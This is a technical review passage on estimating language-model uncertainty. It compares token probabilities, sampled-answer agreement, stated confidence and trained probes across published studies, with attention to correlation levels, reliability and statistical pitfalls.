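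Because CoCoA multiplies by dissimilarity, its score is close to zero when all the samples agree, even if the model gave the answer a low probability. It therefore can't flag an error that the model repeats in every sample, although sequence probability alone sometimes could. This may have contributed to its poor result on the maths problems, along with the difficulty of judging entailment between calculations.

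Combining measures can make little difference. LM-Polygraph includes a hybrid that merges the rankings of a logit-based score and Mahalanobis distance. In the study by Agnimo and colleagues, this hybrid had average AUROCs of 0.44, 0.64, 0.57 and 0.43, the same as length-normalised probability alone.

Bakman and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting that combining several scores for the same question brought a notable improvement. They also report that a very small set of labelled examples was enough and that simple averaging could be very effective. Learned weights, unlike plain averages, may fit only the questions they were trained on. LARS, a small network they tested, learns to score an answer from its words and their probabilities. On GPT-4o-mini, its threshold error rose from 0.048 to 0.289 when the threshold came from maths problems instead of trivia, the largest error for any method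 on that model.

Some apparent gains from combining come from replacing one measure with another. Hobelsberger and colleagues also sampled five answers, each with a stated confidence $C_i$, and computed the share of the total confidence that belonged to the majority answer $\tilde Y$:

$$\hat C=\frac{\sum_i \mathbb 1[Y_i=\tilde Y]\,C_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

On the maths problems, this raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.736 with samples drawn separately, and to 0.775 with all five requested at once. But the stated confidences there averaged 98.8%, so they varied little. If every $C_i$ is the same, it cancels out and $\hat C$ is the agreement rate, so the improvement came almost entirely from agreement among the samples. On trivia questions, where the stated confidences varied more, the same formula lowered the AUROC from 0.700 to 0.690 or 0.645.

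### Why a gain doesn't reveal two quantities

A real gain from combining two measures shows that they don't make all the same mistakes. Such a gain, like positive regression weights, can occur even if both measures are noisy readings of one latent quantity. Suppose a single quantity separates errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.90, and each measure equals that quantity plus independent noise. If the noise has the same variance as the quantity has within each group, each measure alone has an AUROC of 0.82, and their average has 0.85.

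A useful control would combine a measure with a second run of itself. If averaging semantic entropy from two sets of ten samples helps as much as averaging semantic entropy with sequence probability, then sequence probability contributes nothing beyond a second estimate. The comparison would be fairer if both combinations used the same total number of samples.

Two different measures may still measure the same quantity even if combining them works better than combining two runs of one measure. A second run repeats any systematic error in the method, such as an entailment classifier always treating a date and a year as different answers. Sequence probability doesn't make that error, so adding it can help correct the error without measuring a different kind of uncertainty.

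Even a score that has nothing to do with uncertainty can improve a combination. Suppose a measure has an AUROC of 0.75 and correlates at 0.6 with answer length, both among the correct answers and among the errors, while length alone has an AUROC of 0.50. Subtracting 0.6 times the standardised length from the standardised measure raises its AUROC to 0.80. Length contains no information about correctness here, but subtracting it removes variation in the measure that is unrelated to correctness. An ensemble with learned weights would learn this correction and give length a substantial weight.

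## Correlations between the kinds of measure on the same questions

The groups of similar measures in the benchmarks contained only logit-based and sampling-based scores. Other studies have tested whether stated confidence and probes agree with those scores, or with each other, on the same questions. Most compare stated confidence with token probabilities, a comparison that takes only one extra prompt.

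### Four early studies

Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, gave six models five sets of multiple-choice questions. They recorded the probability of the chosen letter as a share of the total for all options. In a second prompt, they showed the model the question, the options and the answer, which they attributed to "a language model", and asked how certain it was of that answer on a six-label scale from "very certain" to "very uncertain". Because the models weren't told whose answer it was, the verbal score is closer to a review of someone else's work than to a self-report.

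For GPT-4, the item-level Spearman correlations between the two scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.47. Among older OpenAI models, they were about zero for the original GPT-3, 0.13 to 0.19 for an instruction-tuned version, and 0.25 to 0.40 for a version with RLHF. Two small open models, Zephyr-7B and Phi-2, ranged from −0.14 to 0.15. Kumar and colleagues describe every coefficient as significant at the 0.01 level, but one is 0.00, which would be significant only with more than 250,000 questions.

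Some disagreements between measures may come from the question. Asked "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", GPT-4 gave "school" a probability of 0.99 and then chose the label "not certain". The two are consistent if the probability reflects which option is marked correct on the test and the label reflects whether the answer is true of any particular person.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, used factual questions with free-form answers. Their prompt told the model to add "certain" or "uncertain" to its answer, and they compared this with the length-normalised probability. A score with only two values can't correlate perfectly with a continuous one. If the share of "uncertain" answers is $q$ and no two answers have the same probability, the Spearman correlation is

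$$\rho=\sqrt{3q(1-q)}\,(2A-1)$$

where $A$ is the chance that a random "uncertain" answer has a lower token probability than a random "certain" one. The highest possible correlation, at $A=1$, is therefore 0.87 if the model says "uncertain" half the time and 0.68 if it does so 19% of the time. The table applies the formula to their results. Natural Questions is a set of real search queries, "Parent" questions ask for a celebrity's mother or father, and "Child" questions ask for the child of that parent.

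| Model | Questions | Share "uncertain" | Correlation across answers | Highest possible | Correlation across ten bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Natural Questions | 19% | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Mistral 7B | Natural Questions | 48% | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | Natural Questions | 19% | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | Parent | 36% | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | Child | 60% | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
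| ChatGPT | Natural Questions | 21% | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| ChatGPT | Parent | 23% | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| ChatGPT | Child | 56% | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.48 |

The limit explains some of the differences between models, but not why the correlations are so low. Solving for $A$ gives values between 0.58 and 0.72, so the two measures agree only a little more often than chance.

For the last column, Ni and colleagues sorted the answers by token probability, divided them into ten equal bins and correlated the bin averages. Suppose the share of "uncertain" answers rises evenly from 10% in the highest-probability bin to 28% in the lowest. The correlation across bins is then 1, while the correlation across answers is 0.15. The correlation across bins can therefore show that a trend exists, but not how well one measure predicts the other for a single answer.

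*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) compared all four kinds of measure, plus a version of P(True), on eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families. It examined how well the methods' estimates align and which method is most reliable. Trained probes were the most reliable, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is related to AUROC. But the probes had an advantage because they learned from about 11,000 labelled questions in one task and 54,000 labelled statements in the other, while the other methods had no training data.

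For questions, Mahaut and colleagues used an unusual logit-based measure. They averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in the question instead of those in the answer, so the score measures how probable the question is under the model. A correlation between stated confidence and this score wouldn't be comparable with those from the other studies, even though both kinds of score are called "sequence probability".

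In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Pawitan and Holmes, 2025), the stated confidence scores clustered too tightly for the correlation coefficient to be informative. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave a confidence of 100 to all their answers about whether 250 arguments were valid, so the correlation with any other measure is undefined. On 187 questions about causation, Pawitan and Holmes instead compared median token probabilities at higher and lower stated confidence. The printed median for GPT-4o was 0.977 when it stated a confidence of at least 95 and 0.9999 when it stated less, whereas agreement would give the higher median at the higher confidence. The medians for GPT-4 Turbo are reversed in the same way. The paper may have printed the medians in the wrong order, because its text describes the relationship only as "much weaker" than that between token probability and another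 behaviour it studied.

Whether a model keeps its answer when told to think again is similar to a flip rate under a change of prompt. It had a strong positive association with token probability and a modest one with stated confidence. On the causal questions, GPT-4o kept 93% of its answers when its stated confidence was at least 95, and 77% otherwise.

### Thirty models and ten tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested far more models, 30 from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Eight of their ten tasks were classification problems, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions mean the same thing. Each model output its chosen option and a confidence score from 0 to 10, and the logit-based measure was the probability the model assigned to that option.

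The item-level correlations average 0.135 but vary widely. For the Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, they ranged from −0.09 to 0.82 over eight tasks and two prompts. On a task about combinations of concepts, changing the prompt raised the correlation from 0.44 to 0.82. Many of the tasks have about 200 questions, which gives a single coefficient a standard error of roughly 0.07, so sampling error can't explain differences this large.

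The mean item-level correlation was 0.172 for instruction-tuned models and 0.118 for base models, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). When the measures are averaged within each combination of task, model and prompt, base models have the higher correlation, at 0.26 compared with −0.005 for instruction-tuned models. The correlation between these averages is 0.483 when both types of model are combined.

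Larger base models had higher item-level correlations, but among instruction-tuned models the correlation stayed flat or fell with size. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because small base models tend to repeat one or two confidence scores, while large instruction-tuned models give nearly every chosen option a probability close to 1. Newer versions didn't always have higher correlations. The mean correlation rose from 0.06 for Llama 3 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1, but fell from 0.34 for Qwen2.5 to 0.22 for Qwen3.

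They also report that correlations tend to be higher on easier tasks, but the evidence is weak. The slope across the eight tasks isn't significantly different from zero unless Ruin Names is excluded. In that task, models choose which misspelling of a film or band name is funny. They did poorly on it, yet the two measures agreed unusually well, perhaps because both reflected how familiar the spelling looked.

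In a test with three models, the mean correlation fell from 0.27 with the normal prompt to 0.18 after irrelevant remarks such as "Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy," 0.15 after criticism, and 0.13 after praise. Average stated confidence rose in all three cases. An instruction to report the softmax probabilities had no significant effect on the correlation.

The figure of 0.135 may also slightly overstate agreement. The prompts contained example confidence scores, and Zhang and colleagues chose them partly because they produced higher correlations in a trial on three of the tasks. When both examples had the same score, models varied their own scores less and the correlation fell.

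### Stated confidence as a lossy channel

Zhang and colleagues interpret stated confidence as a "lossy channel" from internal confidence to the text a user sees. If a model outputs 9 or 10 whether its internal confidence is 0.6 or 0.99, the difference is lost. Using more of the scale preserves more of the order of the internal confidences, but it doesn't make the scores calibrated, because they can still all be too high.

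The formula for two-valued scores gives an idea of how much coarseness alone can explain. Suppose a model's internal confidence is different for every answer, and it reports this faithfully but uses only the scores 9 and 10, keeping 9 for the answers it is least sure of:

| Share of answers with a score of 10 | Spearman correlation with internal confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.52 |
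| 95% | 0.38 |
| 99% | 0.17 |

To bring the correlation down to 0.135, the model would have to give the same score to more than 99% of its answers. This figure is only approximate for Zhang and colleagues' data, because they averaged Pearson correlations, but their stated scores often varied more than that. The two 14-billion-parameter Qwen base models, for example, had standard deviations of 1.23 and 0.71 on the ten-point scale. The stated scores must therefore also be noisy, or carry information about something other than the probability of the chosen option.

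Coarseness also had a limited role in their regression over 363 combinations of task, model and prompt. A spread of stated scores one standard deviation wider was associated with a correlation 0.19 standard deviations higher. Model size had the same coefficient, and one of the tasks had a larger effect. The spread of the scores was a much stronger predictor of the gap between the two measures' values, which was larger when the scores were more spread out.

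The channel metaphor assumes that the model has a single internal confidence to report. Zhang and colleagues describe token probability as only a proxy for that confidence, not the ground truth. A report could correlate at 0.135 with the token probabilities either because it is a noisy report of the same internal quantity or because it is an accurate report of a different one.

### Stated confidence and sampled answers

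For the two tasks with free-form answers, Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with semantic entropy over five sampled answers, with the sign reversed so that a positive correlation means agreement. They averaged the stated confidence over the same five answers, which reduces noise and makes both scores describe the question. They tested ten pairs of Llama and Mistral models, and the means below come from averaging their published correlations:

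| Task | Base models: mean (range) | Instruction-tuned models: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.25) |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.19 (−0.03 to 0.36) | 0.40 (0.15 to 0.59) |

The mean of 0.40 for instruction-tuned models on trivia is three times the mean for classification tasks. Part of the difference may come from averaging over five answers, and part from the wider range of difficulty in trivia questions, which can produce anything from five identical answers to five different ones.

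The prompts may have lowered the correlations for base models. They included earlier questions and answers with random confidence scores from 0 to 10, so a base model that continued the pattern would produce another random number. The near-zero correlations on CoQA could come from base models imitating the examples as much as from an inability to estimate their own uncertainty.

When there are only two options, the probability of the top option and the entropy over all options rank all questions identically. Yet on the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same, the larger Qwen2.5 model's stated confidence correlated at 0.58 with top probability and −0.36 with entropy, again with the sign of the entropy reversed. These figures seem to show that stated confidence follows top probability but not entropy. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two logit-based measures capture different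 internal views of reliability, but this can't be the reason for the change of sign, because the two rankings are the same.

The more likely reason is that the verbal scores were different. The comparison with entropy used the average of the confidence scores the model gave for each option separately. With two options, a model that is sure of one might give scores of 10 and 0, and one that can't decide might give 5 and 5, but both average 5. With four options, a sure model might average 2.5 and an unsure one 5, which would produce a negative correlation even if the model reported its uncertainty perfectly.

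### Stated confidence, probes and sampling in five Qwen models

Ghosh and colleagues also include probes in their comparison. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three sets of factual questions and three sets of maths problems. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set, or cells, had 500 questions, 100 of them for testing. They preregistered five hypotheses. The data contradicted two, didn't support a third and supported a fourth only partly. They couldn't test the fifth, which compared base and instruction-tuned models, because the base model used essentially two of the five confidence labels.

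One of the contradicted hypotheses was that different ways of asking for confidence would give similar results. They asked for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and for a decision to answer or pass. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero. They required a Spearman correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats:

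| Formats | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.13 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.07 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.25 |

The requirement was hard to meet with such coarse scores. If a model passes on about a quarter of the questions, even perfect agreement with a continuous score gives a correlation of only 0.75, and ties in the other format lower the maximum further. But this ceiling can't explain a correlation of zero or less. When the models stated a confidence of 90 or more, they passed 27% of the time, although under these rules passing makes sense only when confidence is below 67%. Researchers who use only one verbal format can't tell whether a low correlation with token probabilities is due to the model or to the format.

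Pawitan and Holmes found a similar result when they asked models for fair betting odds. In two of the three models, the odds had no significant association with stated confidence. GPT-4o gave even odds, which would mean 50% confidence, on 55% of its answers to the causal questions, but it seemed to misinterpret the request.

Recalibration raised the pooled correlation between stated confidence and probe scores from 0.086 to 0.83, mostly by bringing out differences in difficulty between cells, so the pooled correlation doesn't show how well the two agree on questions within a cell. Ghosh and colleagues plot the correlations for individual cells and describe the agreement between sampling and probes as moderate in most of them, but they don't give a summary figure.

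The probes' training labels favour that agreement. For each question, the model gave ten answers, and the probe learned to predict whether their semantic entropy was above or below the median for that cell, not whether the answer was correct. Probes on the best layers reached average AUROCs of 0.88 on factual questions and 0.79 on maths problems. If the label splits the questions in half, the formula for two-valued scores turns these into rank correlations of 0.66 and 0.50 between the probe's output and its label. Moderate agreement with sampling is therefore expected from any probe whose training worked. A probe trained to predict correctness would be a more independent comparison.

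Some of the agreement may also come from the wording of the questions. As a baseline, Ghosh and colleagues trained a classifier that uses only the words in a question, with rare words weighted more heavily. In nine of the eleven cells with factual questions and a valid probe, this classifier did at least as well as the probe did at the first layer where it became useful. For the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on questions about well-known subjects, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.80 for the probe at that layer.

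One of the datasets, PopQA, contains many questions of the same form, such as "What is George Rankin's occupation?" If models give more consistent answers about occupations than about, say, dates, the word "occupation" alone can predict some of the disagreement among samples. Probes on later layers did better than the classifier, with an AUROC of 0.88 in the same example. But Ghosh and colleagues counted a probe as valid only if it beat the classifier at some layer, so the comparison at the best layer is biased in the probe's favour.

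They had also expected disagreements to fall into distinct types that depend on features of the question. With a cut-off of 0.5 after recalibration, they found 90 cases of low stated confidence with high agreement among samples, and only nine of the reverse. This imbalance is mostly due to the cut-off, not to a strong tendency to understate confidence. In nearly all the cells, recalibrated stated confidence never rose above 0.5, so the reverse could hardly occur. Without a cut-off, the average difference between the two scores was −0.006, and neither the length of the question nor the presence of dates, digits or several names predicted the difference.

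### Confidence in single words of a translation

*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) compared measures for individual tokens instead of whole answers. The models Aya23 and Llama 3 70B had translated English texts into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, and human annotators had marked the errors. The models stated their confidence in five ways, including listing doubtful passages and giving a number or label for each word or token.

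The numbers that models gave when asked about their uncertainty had Spearman correlations of −0.14 to 0.19 with token probability and token entropy. Asking for a number for each word gave the highest average correlations, from 0.13 to 0.17. For Aya23, asking for a number for each token gave a slightly negative average correlation.

The two kinds of score measure different things here. A translator who hesitates between two good synonyms gives each a moderate probability, but can be sure that either is correct. The same problem arises with "flows" and "runs" in the Baghdad example, and here it arises at every word. Marashian and colleagues also gave every token in a word the same verbal score, which adds another mismatch because the first token of a long word may be uncertain while the rest are almost determined by it.

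Stated confidence detected errors about as well as the logit-based measures, although neither did well. This is consistent with the low correlations. If 5% of tokens are wrong, two measures that each have an AUROC of 0.75 and share only their relation to errors would have a correlation of just 0.04. The best verbal method correlated with token probability more strongly than that.

### Near-perfect correlations in reasoning models

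One study reports much higher correlations. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, examined words such as "therefore", "wait" and "alternatively" at the start of paragraphs in the written reasoning of four models with 32 billion parameters. Some of these words were more probable in reasoning that led to a correct answer, and others in reasoning that led to an error. For each model, they compared the difference in probability between the two groups of words with the model's stated confidence:

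| Model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| s1.1-32B | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| s1-32B | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Hwang and colleagues describe a comparison for each piece of reasoning, but the coefficients almost certainly come from averages over a few groups. The Pearson correlation of 0.80 is not marked as significant at the 5% level. An ordinary test would have found it significant with seven or more data points, so there can have been at most six. The Spearman values are also consistent with so few points. Without ties, six points can give 0.8286, the unrounded value for QwQ-32B, and five can give 0.90. A perfect rank correlation requires only a steady trend over five averages, but it would be very surprising over hundreds of separate answers.

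These results are therefore comparable to those of Ni and colleagues after binning, which raised ChatGPT's correlation from 0.22 to 0.95 on the same answers. They suggest that stated confidence and the choice of words are correlated in aggregate, but the item-level correlation could be 0.2 or 0.8.

### The coefficients side by side

| Study | Models | Task | Pair of measures | Coefficient | Level |
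|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | GPT-4 | Multiple choice | Stated label, option probability | 0.35 to 0.47 | Item |
| Kumar and colleagues | Five other models | Multiple choice | Stated label, option probability | −0.14 to 0.40 | Item |
| Ni and colleagues | Four chat models | Factual questions | "Certain" or "uncertain", length-normalised probability | 0.13 to 0.38 | Item |
| Ni and colleagues | Four chat models | Factual questions | "Certain" or "uncertain", length-normalised probability | 0.12 to 0.95 | Averages of ten bins |
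| Zhang and colleagues | 30 open models | Classification | Stated number, option probability | 0.135 (mean) | Item |
| Zhang and colleagues | 30 open models | Classification | Stated number, option probability | 0.483 | Averages per setting |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20 open models | Passages and trivia | Stated number, semantic entropy | −0.15 to 0.59 | Item |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | Facts and maths | Stated confidence, probe | 0.086 | Pooled |
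| Ghosh and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | Facts and maths | Stated confidence, probe, both recalibrated | 0.83 | Pooled |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | Facts and maths | Three verbal formats | −0.07 to 0.25 | One value per pair for all cells |
| Marashian and colleagues | Aya23, Llama 3 70B | Translation | Five verbal methods, token probability or entropy | −0.14 to 0.19 | Tokens within one language |
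| Hwang and colleagues | Four reasoning models | Reasoning problems | Stated confidence, probability of certain words | 0.80 to 0.99 | Probably five or six averages |

Every coefficient above 0.6 in the table comes from averaging or from recalibration within cells. Item-level correlations that high, such as the 0.82 for Qwen2.5 on one task with one prompt, are rare in these studies. The level of analysis affects the correlation more than the choice of model does. When Ni and colleagues averaged within bins, the correlation for ChatGPT on search queries rose by 0.73, while the four models they tested on those queries differed by only 0.15 at the item level.

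The evidence also covers the kinds of measure unevenly. Nearly all the item-level results involve stated confidence, which has the most obvious problems with ties and formats, so these results may make the four kinds look less alike than they are. The table has no coefficient for probes against token probabilities, and there is no summary figure for the agreement between probes and sampling.

None of these studies covers a frontier model from 2026. The newest models in the table are Qwen3 models from 2025, and the strongest general-purpose model with a reported coefficient is the 2023 version of GPT-4. Extrapolation would be risky because agreement rose with each of the OpenAI models that Kumar and colleagues tested but fell between the two generations of Qwen. Usually only the developer of a closed model can train a probe on it, and outsiders may not be able to see all the token probabilities.

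## How repeatable each measure is

Measures may agree weakly partly because their scores change from one measurement to the next. By the attenuation formula, a measure with a reliability of 0.25 can't have a correlation above 0.5 with any other measure unless their errors are correlated.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes test-retest reliability, which compares separate runs of the same prompt with the same settings, from parallel-forms reliability, which compares prompts that have the same meaning but different wording. Retesting is still necessary at temperature 0 because rounding in the arithmetic can vary and a company can update a model without notice. Differences between reworded prompts are harder to interpret because they may reflect a change in what the prompt asks for rather than random error.

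### Stated confidence

Stated confidence hardly changes when the prompt is fixed and decoding is greedy. Kim and Kang (2026, *Same Answer, Different Confidence*) tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets. When they gave a model its own answer and had it write only the probability again, 97% of the stated values stayed the same.

The wording of the answer matters much more. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and models' stated confidence was on average 0.114 higher for the main form than for the first alternative listed. This exceeds the difference between right and wrong answers, since the main form of the correct answer got only 0.074 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and the alternative form got 0.019 less than the wrong answer.

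Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept each answer fixed and varied how they asked about confidence. They used 99 TriviaQA questions with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. After each model answered, they asked it for the probability that the answer was correct, then for the same probability on a scale from 0 to 100, and then for the probability that the answer was wrong. The scores differed between wordings by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

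Whether 0.084 is a large change depends on how widely the scores vary. If the changes were random and roughly normal, the error in each score would have a standard deviation of 0.074. Reliability would then be 0.91 if the scores had a standard deviation of 0.25, but only 0.45 if they had a standard deviation of 0.10. The same small change in wording therefore lowers reliability more when nearly all of a model's scores are 0.90 or 0.95.

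*Look It Up* (2025) reports the most encouraging figures. On 100 queries, two similar requests for a confidence between 0 and 1 gave scores that correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. The three formats that Ghosh and colleagues compared correlated at no more than 0.25, but those formats differed in much more than wording, and the models they tested were much smaller.

Meyer and colleagues conclude that different ways of eliciting confidence aren't interchangeable measurements of one latent quantity, partly because DeepSeek's follow-up estimates averaged 0.776 although 91% of its answers were right. But this difference in level doesn't affect a correlation, and the follow-up estimates still separated right from wrong answers well (AUROC 0.920).

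Sometimes a model doesn't state a usable confidence at all. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, with five versions of each task prompt and 500 questions per combination. They then asked for a decimal between 0 and 1. For Mistral 7B, the share of replies that contained a readable number depended heavily on how they had worded the task, although the confidence question itself never changed:

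| Benchmark | Standard wording | Instruction moved | Three solved examples | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 0.2% | 94% | 94% | 99% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 5% | 35% | 95% | 100% |
| AG News (topics) | 1% | 37% | 87% | 99% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 21% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 42% | 100% | 29% | 95% |

This may be because the standard wording told the model to reply with only the answer, and the model kept following that instruction. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the 0.2% figure to 32% and the 21% figure to 78%.

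Missing statements like these can distort a correlation. Dropping the unreadable replies limits the comparison to questions that produced a number, and a different task prompt may leave a different set of questions.

### Why one small study found stated confidence so accurate

In the study by Meyer and colleagues, the confidence a model stated with its answer had an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. Other results on TriviaQA are far lower. Hobelsberger and colleagues found 0.70 for a small Llama model, and Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B on 7,858 questions.

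DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, which is one reason to be cautious about their AUROCs. Moving one DeepSeek error from the lowest confidence to the highest would lower DeepSeek's AUROC by 0.11.

Labelling errors also affect the AUROC. Automatic matching had marked 14 DeepSeek answers as wrong, but Meyer and colleagues checked them by hand, corrected four labels and excluded a disputed question. If those five answers had the same spread of confidence as the correct ones, the AUROC without the check would have been about 0.79 instead of 0.956. The same calculation for Sonnet also gives 0.79. Meyer and colleagues checked only the answers marked as wrong, so some wrong answers may still be marked as right. Label errors lower the AUROC less when a model makes many real mistakes. Five mislabelled answers among 50 apparent errors would lower an AUROC of 0.956 only to about 0.91,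 so label errors are unlikely to explain most of the gap to the small Llama model.

That leaves the models and the task as possible explanations. DeepSeek Flash and Sonnet 5 are recent models that answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, and they may well be better at noticing that a trivia question is obscure. But capability alone doesn't ensure that stated confidence tracks correctness. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, six models, most of them frontier models, judged the ages of writers. Stated confidence correlated with correctness at only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5. The correlation was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, and indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4.

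Stated confidence also looked good in comparison with a weak measure. Meyer and colleagues measured agreement with only three extra samples and got AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. In four of DeepSeek's nine errors, all three samples agreed with the wrong answer. A correct answer can at best tie with those errors, so the AUROC for DeepSeek couldn't have exceeded 0.78 even if agreement had ranked the other five errors below every correct answer. More samples might have helped a little, because an answer with a probability of 0.7 gets unanimous support from three samples about a third of the time.

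### Sampled answers

Random error is largest for the sampling-based measures, but it is also the easiest to calculate. If the model gives an answer with probability $p$, the share of $M$ independent samples that match it has a standard error of

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{M}}$$

The last column of the table gives the reliability across questions whose top answer has probability $p$, with $p$ spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The variance of $p$ is then 0.0208 and the average of $p(1-p)$ is 0.167, so the reliability is $0.0208/(0.0208+0.167/M)$.

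| Samples | SE at $p=0.5$ | SE at $p=0.7$ | SE at $p=0.9$ | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The formula is exact for the share of samples that match a fixed answer, but approximate for the agreement rate.

Reliability depends on the questions as well as the number of samples. If $p$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, which can happen when $p$ is the probability of one particular answer, ten samples give a reliability of 0.83 instead of 0.56. A ten-sample score looks much more repeatable on a dataset where the model is either very certain or very uncertain than on a dataset of moderately hard questions.

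Semantic entropy has a further problem, because a small sample tends to miss the rarer answers. In the Baghdad example, with its 0.90 to 0.10 split between the rivers, the true value is 0.33. The discrete version of the measure would give:

| Samples | Average semantic entropy | Standard deviation | Chance that all samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 35% |
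| 100 | 0.32 | 0.07 | almost 0% |

With ten samples, a model that names the wrong river one time in ten is quite likely to score zero. No correction removes this bias completely, because discrete entropy has no unbiased estimator in general, as *SENECA* (2026) notes. *SENECA* proposes an estimator for small samples that has lower error in its experiments but is still biased.

The right number of samples probably depends on the question and on how precise the researcher needs the estimate to be. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates the variance of the semantic entropy as it samples and stops when the estimate reaches the precision the researcher chose, so some questions get more samples than others. For a correlation study, ten samples per question seem too few unless the questions vary a lot in difficulty.

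### Token probabilities

Logit-based scores have almost no random error. Kim and Kang found that when two prompts produced the same answer string, its token scores in a fixed context differed by at most 0.010. They attribute the small differences to processing several inputs in one batch, and found none in a model that processed one input at a time.

The same scores change dramatically with the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and computed its length-normalised probability in two contexts. One contained only the question. The other was the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a short guess and a probability. These are averages over 20 combinations of model and dataset:

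| Score | Mean | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the question alone | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Token probability in the original prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | – | 0.702 |

Stated confidence performs better than token probability in one context and worse in the other. Token probability had a higher AUROC in the original prompt than in the other context in all 20 combinations, so the context changed how the scores ranked the answers, not just the size of the scores.

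This looks like a change in what the score measures. After a bare question, a low score for a short answer may mostly reflect the model's tendency to answer in full sentences. As in the Baghdad example, telling the model to give only a short answer removes that tendency. In one comparison, this instruction alone raised the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722, while asking for a probability barely changed the ranking. The explanation also fits the multiple-choice results, where both prompts asked for a letter and the change of context moved the AUROC comparison by only 0.043 on average.

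Published studies compute token probabilities under different prompts. Kim and Kang note that Kumar and colleagues used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, while Ni and colleagues used one that did. The correlations these studies report between token probability and stated confidence may therefore differ because of the prompts rather than the models.

The order of the options can change a score in a similar way. Suppose a model favours the Tigris over the Euphrates by 0.5 in log-odds, but also favours the letter A over B by 1. The log-odds for the Tigris are then 1.5 when it is option A and −0.5 when it is option B, so the model picks the Euphrates in the second case. Repeating the question in the same order gives the same score each time, so the two orders must be averaged to recover the 0.5.

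Results also depend on the formula used to compute a measure. Using the probability of the first token instead of the length-normalised probability changed the difference in AUROC between stated confidence and token probability by 0.070 after the bare question and by 0.026 in the original prompt. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared the raw probability of the chosen letter with its share of the probability on all valid letters. Switching between them changed the ECE by 0.149 on average and, in the most extreme case, from 0.891 to 0.066. The two can also rank questions differently, because the probability on anything other than a valid letter varies between questions.

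### Probes

Once trained, a probe always gives the same output for the same hidden state. Its results vary with the choice of training questions, layer and dataset. Ghosh and colleagues trained each probe on at most 300 questions and chose the best layer using at most 100 others. The best AUROC ranged from 0.68 on one set of maths problems to 0.94 on questions about well-known subjects. For the 7-billion-parameter base model on well-known subjects, AUROC rose from 0.79 at the first layer to 0.93 at the best one.

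Some of that variation is due to chance. With 50 questions in each class, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05, so the best-scoring of 21 layers will tend to look better than it is. In the smallest model, a probe for hard maths problems had an AUROC of 0.71 on 16 questions and 0.33 on 12 others. Ghosh and colleagues recommend treating that result as noise.

The training labels aren't fully repeatable either, because they come from the semantic entropy of ten samples, and new samples would change some of the labels.

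One could test a probe's reliability directly by training two copies on separate halves of the data and correlating their scores on new questions.

### How much unreliability could explain

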